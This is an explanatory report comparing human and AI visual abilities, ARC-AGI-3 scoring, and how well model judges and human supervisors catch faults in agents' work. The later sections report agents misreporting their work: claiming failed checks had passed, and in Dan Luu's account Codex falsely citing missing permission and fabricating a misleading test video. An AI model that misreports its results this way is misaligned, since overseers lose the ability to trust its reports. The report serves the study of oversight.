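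Training may matter just as much for depth. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports networks that matched human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape. The networks learned from sequences of images showing the same scene from different viewpoints, along with information about how the viewpoint moved. Most photographs on the internet don't come with this kind of data, which could be one reason general models still judge depth badly.

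Both results come from specialized networks, and each covers only one skill. They don't show that a single pass is enough to follow a rope through a dozen crossings, where each step depends on the one before. But they do give reason not to assume that these weaknesses are permanent features of how models work. Some may come from a lack of relevant training.

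## How reliable are the human scores, and how long do the gaps last?

The largest human leads are too big to be flukes, but their exact size is uncertain. Many human scores come from a handful of people, and test designers often keep the questions that people pass and models fail. Some gaps have closed quickly. On ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, the best frontier-model score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months, and to 99.9% with a different harness.

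### Who took the tests

A human score depends on who took the test, how long they had and what help they could use. The table gives these details for the main comparisons between people and models. The last row comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on those games.

| Test | People | Pay | Time limit | Help allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanSightBench | Three ordinary adults per question | Not given | 60 seconds per question | Zooming, but no cropping or enhancing |
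| ActiveVision | Three people, who each did all 85 items | Not given | None | None |
| GauntletBench | Non-experts, number not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Survey of 55 benchmarks | A different group for each benchmark | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| ScreenProof | None | – | – | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public, about ten per game | $115–140 per session, plus $5 per game solved | 20 minutes per game, with a hard stop at 30 | None, and no instructions |

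The GauntletBench row reflects the abstract by Vysotskyi and colleagues, and the survey of 55 benchmarks is the one by Rasheed and colleagues.

Three people are enough to show that a task is possible, but too few to tell us much about how well untrained people do in general. The three who took ActiveVision scored 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%. If they were a random sample, the average for the population they came from would probably be between about 92% and 100%. But researchers who need only three people may well ask students or colleagues, who could be better at visual puzzles than most.

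Papers in this field commonly omit human scores or details of how they were measured. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that introduce question-answering tests based on images. Fifty-two had no human score. Of the other 49, 28 did not report how many people were tested. Only one paper reported a time limit for the people, and only one reported the screen resolution.

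### How viewing conditions change a human score

Kang and colleagues also measured how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten existing benchmarks and reduced each to two answer choices, so guessing would score 50%. Some people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, long enough for a general impression but too short for them to move their eyes around it. Others looked for as long as they liked. People saw the question either before and after the picture or only after it.

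| | Question only after the picture | Question before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Picture shown for as long as people wanted | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Human scores differed by 14 points overall between the best and worst conditions, and by 24 points on one of the ten benchmarks. Thirteen of 20 models beat people who had just a glimpse, but only six beat people who knew the question and took their time.

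Three of the ten benchmarks came with a published human score. On Winoground, the published score was 89.5%, close to the 87.5% that people reached in the best condition of Kang and colleagues' study. On V\*, which tests small details in high-resolution pictures, the published score was 98.95%, but people in the study reached only 60.6%. The comparison is rough because the study used a sample of 96 questions and a different answer format. But the most likely reason for the difference is that the study's pictures were at most 6.7 inches wide and people couldn't zoom in. Someone who checks an agent's work from small previews would have the same handicap.

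### What a good comparison needs

For comparisons with models, Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and letting them take as long as they want to look. People and models should get the same questions, answer options and scoring. Restoring the original answer options, up to five per question, lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points. If a question depends on small visual details, people should be able to zoom in, or the researchers should say that the display limited the score. Papers should also report how many people answered each question and how often they agreed.

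*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for AI model reports, calls for reports to give the number of people in a human comparison, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. A report with no human comparison should explain why.

By these standards, ARC-AGI-3 has the best-documented human baseline of the tests in the table. HumanSightBench states its time limit and viewing rules, but Su and colleagues acknowledge that people and models viewed the pictures under different conditions. People could zoom in on the originals, while some models received resized copies that may have lost fine detail.

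### How choosing hard questions widens a gap

Even a careful human score can mislead if the designers chose the questions based on what models get wrong. Suppose a model answers 9,500 of 10,000 questions correctly, a score of 95%. If the designers make the test harder by removing 9,000 of the questions it solved, the model gets 500 of the remaining 1,000 right, and its score drops to 50%.

In general, if a model's original accuracy is p and the designers remove a share r of all the questions, taking only ones it solved, its new score is

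(p − r) ÷ (1 − r).

Here that is (0.95 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 0.5.

Suppose people also got 95% of the original questions right, but their mistakes were unrelated to the model's. They would still score about 95% on the remaining 1,000. The new test would show a 45-point human lead, although people and the model had the same score on the full set.

Another model with 95% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would also keep its 95%, so screening can change how models rank against each other. Su and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't name the models they used for screening, so readers can't tell whether those models were among the eight tested or how screening affected the ranking.

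Keeping only questions that people answered correctly also widens the gap. If each of three reviewers had a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, all three would be right on about 73% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). They would score 100% on a test made only of those questions, but a fourth reviewer with the same ability would still miss about one in ten. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the screening removes some hard ones, and the fourth reviewer would probably do better. But a new person might still score below 100% on HumanSightBench.

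Questions that people find easy and nearly all models fail may be uncommon outside tests built to collect them. Kang and colleagues drew their questions at random from existing benchmarks. People got 518 of them right in the best viewing condition, and only two of those were missed by at least nine of the 11 strongest models. Each question had two possible answers, so models would sometimes have guessed correctly. The true number is therefore probably higher, but such questions still seem to have been rare.

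Selection exaggerates a gap, but the failures are real. The imaginary model did get 500 questions wrong, and an agent whose work consisted mostly of such questions would often fail. This kind of selection also cannot explain the human lead on ActiveVision. A program generated those items from random shapes and positions, and Zhang and colleagues describe no step that removed the ones models could solve. However, they chose the 17 kinds of task because they expected these tasks to require repeated looking.

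### How much could be luck?

Small tests also leave room for chance. The best coding agent on ActiveVision, Claude Code with Fable 5, solved 43 of 85 items, or 50.6%. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n items is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

which here is √(0.506 × 0.494 ÷ 85), or about 5.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 40 to 61%.

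Even the top of that range is far below the lowest human score of 94.1%, so luck can't explain the human lead. The differences between agents are less certain. Codex solved 32 items, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 27 to 48%, so Fable 5's advantage over it could be partly luck.

Results for single tasks are weaker still, because each task has only five items. For example, Codex solved none of the five pictures of tangled loops, but an agent with a true success rate of 45% would fail all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). The other two agents also scored zero, which makes luck less likely, but all three saw the same five pictures, which may have been unusually hard.

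HumanSightBench has 2,876 questions, but it tests some abilities with only ten, so each of those questions is worth ten percentage points of the ability's score. On recognizing actions, Qwen 3.8 Max scored 90% and GPT-6 Astra scored 60%, a difference of three questions.

### The ARC games and the people who played them

ARC-AGI-3 is the third in a series of tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and it has one of the largest human samples of any AI test. Frontier models went from failing it almost completely to beating its human baseline within months.

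The first, ARC-AGI-1, came out in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that need more steps. People took an average of about 30 seconds per puzzle in the first test and 300 seconds in the second.

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 games. Each has a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a few actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things and seeing what changes. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

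The foundation tested people in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and knew nothing about it beforehand. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. (The foundation's later announcement of the human data gives 458 participants.) A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had completed every level.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." These numbers measure different things. The 100% means that at least two people completed each game, not that the average person scored 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games (42%) were successful. In one game, only two of 14 people finished. The private games used to test models are harder, so the average person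 would probably complete fewer than 42% of them.

### How the scoring works

The AI figure of 0.26% measures efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model completes, the score is

level score = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline for that level. A model that matches the baseline scores 100%. One that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. (Taken literally, the formula allows a maximum of 132%, although the paper's text gives 115%.) Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves.

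The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 counts twice, and so on. Levels that the model doesn't complete score zero. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions, and a model completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%, and its score for the game is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 11.25%.

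The model has completed more than half the levels but scores 11%. A cap also stops very efficient play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones. A player who completes only the first three levels can score at most 6 ÷ 15, or 40%, however few actions they take.

So a model can complete some levels and still score below 1%. If it completed only the first level of every five-level game, and took five times the baseline number of actions, it would score about 0.3%. Many of the people would also have scored far below 100% under these rules, because most attempts at the public games ended before the last level.

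ARC Prize has changed the baseline, h. At first, h was the number of actions taken by the second-best person on each level. ARC Prize found that luck could affect this number too much, because in at least one level a player's early choice could rule out the shortest solution. It now uses the median among the people who completed the level. It also raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one slightly weak level would no longer keep an otherwise excellent player below 100%.

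This change could greatly affect a score on a single level. Suppose the second-best person took 12 actions, the median person took 20, and a model took 24. The model's score would rise from 25% under the old baseline to 69% under the new one. But ARC Prize reports that the two changes together raised overall scores by only about half a point, for both people and AI.

The median still leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. If only four of ten people finish a hard level, the baseline describes a typical finisher, who is probably better at the level than a typical person.

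### From under 1% to 99.9%

At the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of the four frontier models in the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The table shows its scores at each level of reasoning effort, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

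| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ in what information they retain. The standard one, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes Astra writes for itself. The other uses OpenAI's own tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condense the record when it gets long.

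This difference mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with no extra reasoning in OpenAI's harness, but only 62.7% with maximum reasoning in the standard one. Much of its trouble in the standard harness therefore seems to have come from losing track of what it had worked out. A supervisor who saw only the lower score could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Astra was unable to solve the games.

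Harnesses could already raise scores in March, but much less dependably. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one designed by researchers at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that a harness designed around particular games helps little on new ones. OpenAI's tools for managing long records weren't made for these games, so Astra's 99.9% is better evidence of general ability than Opus 4.6's 97.1%.

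The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is the fairest measure of how much the models themselves improved, because both scores come from minimal harnesses. The 99.9% score reflects both a better model and better support for its memory. That score may still be more relevant to someone deciding what to delegate, since people normally use a model with its maker's tools.

At maximum effort in OpenAI's harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. It therefore learned the games from less experience than the median person who completed them. But the scoring rules did not penalize thinking, and the people earned their bonus for finishing games, not for using few actions. With half an hour per game, they had good reason to try actions just to see what happened.

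People were still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game if it played each of the set's 55 games once. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

### What the games show about forecasts

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games, because models would need far more exploration. Its specialists had spent years on this question and had built the test themselves. Yet Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency within about six months of the launch.

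This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that a particular gap will last, including predictions about counting or following lines. It doesn't show that those gaps will close as quickly, because the games test something different. The foundation designed them to be hard to reason about but not hard to see. Each board has 4,096 cells with exact colours and stays still until the player acts.

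Astra took advantage of this by writing the boards down in shorthand. One of its notes recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way the player was facing. With a photograph of tangled ropes, the hard part is working out what to write down.

The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that success on them amounts to general intelligence.

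### How fast have other gaps closed?

The best way to measure how fast a gap closes is to give the same test to new models over several years, but such results are hard to find for simple vision. When the BLINK vision test was released in 2024, people scored about 44 points higher than the best model. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) found a gap of about the same size on 388 questions modelled on children's textbooks and vision tests. Adults scored 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. In a smaller pilot study, that model scored about 20 points lower than six-year-olds.

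The matching gaps show that researchers could still find simple visual tasks on which people had as large a lead as two years before. They don't show that models made no progress in that time, because the questions were different. Rasheed and colleagues gave both tests to newer models in September 2026 but combined the results with those of other benchmarks, so their scores don't show how far either gap has closed.

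BabyVision also shows that simple tasks aren't always easy for everyone. Chen and colleagues say even three-year-olds solve its tasks effortlessly, but adults got only 80% right when they had to find matching items.

There are better records for some other tests. The table shows how long it took for scores on three of them to rise.

| Test | Early best AI score | Later AI score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
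| ARC-AGI-3, minimal harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | About 6 months |
| OSWorld | 12.24% (April 2024) | 72.6% (December 2025) | About 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-1, private puzzles | About 20% (2020) | 53.5% (2024) | About 4 years |

People completed 72.36% of the 369 computer tasks in *OSWorld*, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0. According to the online essay *the machine that learned to click*, the company Simular announced a score just above that in December 2025, 20 months after *OSWorld* was released. Those 20 months are only a rough guide to how long the gap lasted, because the two scores may come from different versions of the test. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presented a revised version that July.

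The ARC-AGI-1 scores come from winning or leading systems in public contests, not from general-purpose models. The foundation credits the 2024 jump to a new method, test-time training, in which a system keeps learning while it takes the test. Gaps don't necessarily close at a steady rate, so a few slow years are weak evidence that the next few will be slow.

A gap can also close partly because models have been trained on similar questions. The foundation suspects this happened with its first two tests. While solving one ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 referred to the colours by their correct ARC code numbers, although nothing in its instructions explained the code. This suggests that its training data contained many ARC puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games different from the public ones, which should make such training less useful.

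HumanSightBench has results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra on the same questions, so comparing them can show which visual gaps are closing faster. The table shows how often each model failed a question on all three tries.

| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol failed | GPT-6 Astra failed | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing lines | 72.0% | 16.0% | 78% |
| Recognizing shapes | 38.1% | 10.1% | 73% |
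| Direction and change of viewpoint | 76.9% | 43.5% | 43% |
| Reading the exact text | 83.2% | 54.7% | 34% |
| Counting | 89.3% | 72.5% | 19% |
| Visual reasoning | 59.4% | 50.0% | 16% |

Between these two models, most failures at tracing lines disappeared, while most failures at counting remained. The exact reductions are uncertain, partly because the test has only 25 questions on tracing lines and 32 on visual reasoning. If Su and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to remove easy questions, they would also have exaggerated the progress by lowering its score more than Astra's. But this selection would not easily explain why some abilities improved so much more than others.

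New tests will probably continue to show large human leads as models improve, even if tasks on which people are far ahead are becoming rarer in ordinary work. When models master a test, researchers tend to replace it with one built around what models still get wrong. The ARC Prize Foundation calls the gap it measures a moving target by definition.

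## Can another model do the checking?

Another model can do only part of the checking. It can catch faults that the first model missed, but models tend to make the same mistakes, so it catches fewer than its own accuracy suggests. Most measurements of this overlap come from text questions, so its size for visual faults is uncertain. Agents' checks of their own work are even weaker, partly because agents often skip them. When code can measure a fault directly, a test in code is usually better than a model's check.

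### Why shared misses matter

In one case from *VeriCUA* (2026), a study of how to verify agents' work, an agent exported a video with its text at the top of the frame instead of the centre. Every AI judge that assessed the finished export passed it. A verifier that went back to a preview frame found the mistake. Adding more judges to assess the export would not have helped, because they all missed the same mistake.

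A formula shows how much this matters. Let a be the share of faults that the maker of the work fails to notice, b the share that the checker misses, and r the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, r is 0. If both always miss the same faults, r is 1. The chance that both miss a fault is

P = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

The first term is the chance that both miss it if their misses are unrelated, and the second is the extra risk from the overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim.

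If the maker and the checker each miss 30% of faults, the first term is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. With a correlation of 0.6, the second term adds 0.6 × 0.21, or 12.6%, so about 22% of faults get past both.

| Correlation of misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the maker's misses that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 28% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

The last column matters most to a supervisor, because a checker that finds 70% of faults when tested alone may find only 28% of the faults still in the work.

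This is also a good argument for a human checker. If a person's misses were unrelated to the maker's, the person could miss 72% of all faults and still do as well as the second model with a correlation of 0.6, because 0.3 × 0.72 is also about 22%. In practice, people's misses are probably related to the maker's, since tiny or faint faults are hard for everyone. In the visual search study, most searches that were hard for people were also hard for models.

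### How similar are models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. A model acting as judge also overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

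In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend among 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. They also asked nine models to mark free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model got 51% right on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model got 41%.

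Those models are now old, but newer work finds the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

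votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel on one set of questions and better on the others. Kohli estimates that panels of people have about twice as many independent votes as the panel of models.

The correlation of 0.6 in the earlier example is the highest Kohli measured. It was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. At the average correlation of 0.39, if two checkers each miss 30% of faults, about 17% of faults would get past both.

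Choosing a checker from another company may therefore help less than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (9.8%), and with a second kind of classifier it was slightly higher.

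If both models miss 30% of faults, the formula implies that lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of faults that both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Halving the checker's miss rate to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces that share to 10.4%. A more accurate checker is usually the better choice, although the gain may be smaller in practice because accurate models also tend to share more errors.

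Larger panels are also limited by the questions that every model gets wrong, because no vote among the models can get those right. Chen (2026) measured this limit across 67 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. On a set of 330 maths problems, all 67 models failed the same 17, or 5.2%, about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. The limit is much tighter for some visual tasks. On ActiveVision, most items were answered wrongly by all six models tested without tools, so no vote among those models could have scored above about 35%.

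There is little direct evidence on whether models make the same visual errors, and it is mixed. In HumanSightBench, four models misread "cirto" as "grito" on every try. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had very different success rates at judging whether something was within reach. How much models' errors overlap probably depends on the kind of error, so overlap measured on text is only a rough guide to overlap in visual errors.

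Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. You ask each model about a statement and its opposite, such as "the menu covers the text" and "the menu does not cover the text". If two models both accept both statements, they share at least one error. In their tests, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It can't expose the rest, because models that consistently give the same wrong answer don't contradict themselves.

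### How well do vision models judge pictures?

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 as judges on more than 4,000 pieces of work with planted errors. Some were written answers about a picture, such as one that called a dalmatian a labrador. Others were generated images with errors such as a shop sign reading "COEFEE" or a shadow pointing toward the light.

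The table shows how often the judges missed the error, as a range across the four models. When scoring one item, a judge missed the error if it gave the damaged version the same score as the original. When comparing two, it missed the error if it did not prefer the original. When given a correct example, it missed the error if it gave the damaged version a perfect score.

| How the model judged | Errors missed in written answers | Errors missed in generated images |
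|---|---|---|
| Scored one item, no criteria | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| Scored one item on named criteria | 25–33% | 33–47% |
| Scored one item against a correct example | 15–22% | 22–30% |
| Compared two items on named criteria | 12–16% | 18–26% |

Comparing two versions worked best, though a newly built page rarely has a second version. Comparison also made the judges too likely to report a difference. When two versions of an image differed only by a harmless change, the judges still preferred one more than 80% of the time. Higher reasoning effort generally made the comparisons worse. Judges also sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the score.

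These miss rates probably overstate how often the models miss everyday faults, because Khan and colleagues removed errors that were too obvious. They also report no human score under the same conditions. The people who checked the planted errors could compare each damaged version with the original, which made the errors much easier to see. The results show that the models don't reliably catch subtle errors, but they don't show how much better an untrained person would do.

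A smaller comparison suggests that judging pictures is harder for models than judging text. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same 48 pieces of office work. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 on the 24 text items and −0.26 on the 24 visual items. With so few items, the visual result is compatible with no correlation, but it is clearly worse than the text result.

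*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* used models to review whole runs, including the screenshots. The audit re-examined 150 runs that automatic checkers had marked as failures and found that 23 of those verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded, and in seven the task itself was broken.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet reviewed all 150 runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them. The models disagreed on only 11 verdicts, all among those 104, so they agreed on about 89% of the runs that people also reviewed. The two human groups agreed with each other on 86%, but each model agreed with each human group on only 76–82%. Shared errors would make the models agree more with each other than with people, as they did here, but agreement alone doesn't show who was right.

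The two models also found fewer of the checkers' wrong rejections without screenshots. One found 8 instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

Because the audit covered only failures, it can't show how often a checker passes bad work, which is the greater danger for a supervisor. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives some evidence. An expert rechecked 30 runs that had counted as successes and rejected eight. In one of the eight, the agent was supposed to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

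### Agents that check their own work

An agent checking its own work is the worst case in the formula. If it misses 30% of faults and misses the same ones on a second look, the correlation is 1 and the check catches none of them. A second look can do better if it uses new evidence, such as a picture of the finished page. But the coding agents in ActiveVision submitted wrong answers even after marking their own mistakes on a picture.

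Agents often don't look at the design at all. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 coding agents designs for complete web and phone applications, and told them to look at the picture of each page before writing it and to check each finished page against the design. In 44.5% of runs the agent never opened the pictures, and in 73.0% it skipped the page-by-page check.

These omissions seem to reflect habit more than ability. OpenAI's Codex can view images, but agents running in it never opened the pictures in 71.1% of runs, compared with 21.8% for Claude Code and Cursor. Some of this could be easy to fix by having the harness reject a page until the agent has opened both pictures, but that wouldn't help if the agent can't see the fault.

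Agents' reports were sometimes wrong as well. In 8.3% of runs, a check failed and the agent reported that it had passed. For example, one agent building a job board ran a test script that stopped early because a download tool was missing. In its closing message, the agent still reported that the login and the pages had worked.

An agent can also produce misleading visual evidence. The software engineer Dan Luu describes a case in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, though this is one person's report about a GPT-5-era model from 2025. Luu asked Codex to find the code change that had broken part of an interface. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test confirmed it.

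Luu then asked for a video of the bug in the normal test browser. Codex wrongly replied that it lacked permission, and offered a recording from another browser set-up. The video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. But when Luu tried both versions by hand, the bug did not appear. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced the failure.

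Luu found this problem only by running the real program. Good eyesight would not have exposed it, because the video really did show a failure. A supervisor who reviews only the evidence that an agent selects can miss problems in the same way.

But Luu also reports that asking separate agents to check an alleged bug substantially reduced false reports, and that having them examine different evidence, such as the video and the code that produced it, helped further. This fits the formula, because two checks that use different evidence are less likely to miss the same things.

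*WebVR* (2026) supports the same idea for web pages. Model judges agreed most closely with five design experts when given both the page's code and a video of it. Judges with only the code could give a high score to a completely blank page, while judges with only the video missed fine differences.

### Where model judges match people

Models can be good judges of whether a task succeeded overall. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), three people re-scored agents' runs in 16 applications without seeing the model judge's scores. Of 480 runs that the judge had accepted, they rated 475 as complete successes, five as partial successes and none as failures. Of 480 that it had rejected, they rated 25 as complete successes. After adjusting for how often the judge accepts runs, its estimated agreement with people was 97%.

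Models have also judged appearance well in some studies. In *WebRISE* (2026), a model's visual judgements of generated web pages matched the majority of people in 81% of cases, close to the 85% agreement between two people. *ReLook* (2025) cites a study from *ArtifactsBench* (2025) in which models and professional web developers agreed more than 90% of the time on matters such as layout and visual fidelity.

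These findings are consistent with the high miss rates for planted errors, because many runs clearly succeed or clearly fail, and a judge can get those right without noticing small details. Suppose 4% of runs fail only because of a visual fault. A judge that misses the fault in three-quarters of those runs but gets everything else right would still agree with people on 97% of runs.

High agreement can also come from a lenient measure. Luera, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *MLLM as a UI Judge* that when three older models rated interfaces on a seven-point scale, they came within one point of people's ratings more than 75% of the time. But people's average ratings for qualities such as clarity and ease of use were all close to 6, so a judge that always answered 6 would probably have done well too. The models were more useful for choosing between two screens when people clearly preferred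 one.

A specialized critic can be better than a general model at a narrow task. ProofJudge, the small critic in *ScreenProof*, raised far fewer false alarms than the frontier models, but it missed most faults.

### When a test in code is better

Code can detect some visual faults by measurement. For example, it can read the positions of two panels from the browser and test whether they overlap. They overlap if each panel's left edge is to the left of the other's right edge and each panel's top edge is above the other's bottom edge. The test is exact, gives the same result every time, and can run on every page.

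A model can also take such measurements during its own check. In *WebCoder* (2026), the judge operates the finished application before grading it. On one page, it measured a gap of 451 pixels between two cards and compared pixels to confirm that something was covering the numerals. A judge that works this way relies less on its general impression of the page.

Coded checks of a program's final state have a good record of avoiding false passes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that reviewers manually checked every run that the OSWorld-Verified scripts had passed in its experiments and found no false passes. In the audit of failed runs, none of the 24 verdicts from WorkArena, a test of office software, was clearly wrong, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 12%.

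These scripts usually err by rejecting good work. In the OSWorld-Verified review, two people independently found 37 and 35 correct solutions that the scripts had failed. For example, one agent had added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked only column C. Such mistakes are wasteful, but less dangerous than false passes if a person reviews the rejected work.

A coded check can also measure the wrong thing. Guo, Li and colleagues tested whether buttons and other controls worked by checking whether the web address changed, and the results matched human judgement only 50% of the time. Some pages changed their content without changing the address, and others changed the address but showed an error page. Agreement rose to 88% when the code checked for a change in the content instead. Both figures come from only 24 controls.

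Measurement alone also cannot show whether a layout is wrong, because the overlap test would flag intended overlaps, such as a floating button, as well as mistakes.

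## Do people who can see an error notice it when supervising?

People often don't notice errors they are able to see. In one study, programmers fixed only 39% of the errors in an agent's code when the code passed its tests, and they were usually confident in the work they got wrong. Even expert mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers in a setting where cancer was common. Studies of people supervising agents have mostly used code and web research, so the evidence about visual faults, such as broken layouts, is less direct.

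### Errors that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each did six short tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function, such as one that adds up a member's charges. People could read and change the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, but the researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functions.

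Two of each person's six functions were correct. Two had silent defects, which the checks didn't catch. The other two had visible failures, where the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. People readily noticed the visible failures, since they couldn't move on until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%).

| Function | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
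|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges two classes when one starts as the other ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops people from the second class they attend | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Keeps the request listed first, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
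| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Only one person fixed the defect in the class times function, but people were almost as confident about it as they were about the other functions. In 34 of the 43 cases where someone left a defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

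The 39% could be too high or too low for ordinary work. The agent made a mistake in four of every six tasks, far more often than a good agent would, and people who expect few errors may look less carefully. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check serious work more.

### Checking the wrong thing

In 65 of the 71 cases, people checked the agent's work beyond the required test. In 23 of those cases, the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40 cases, people examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of those 35, they saw the evidence but didn't realize what it meant.

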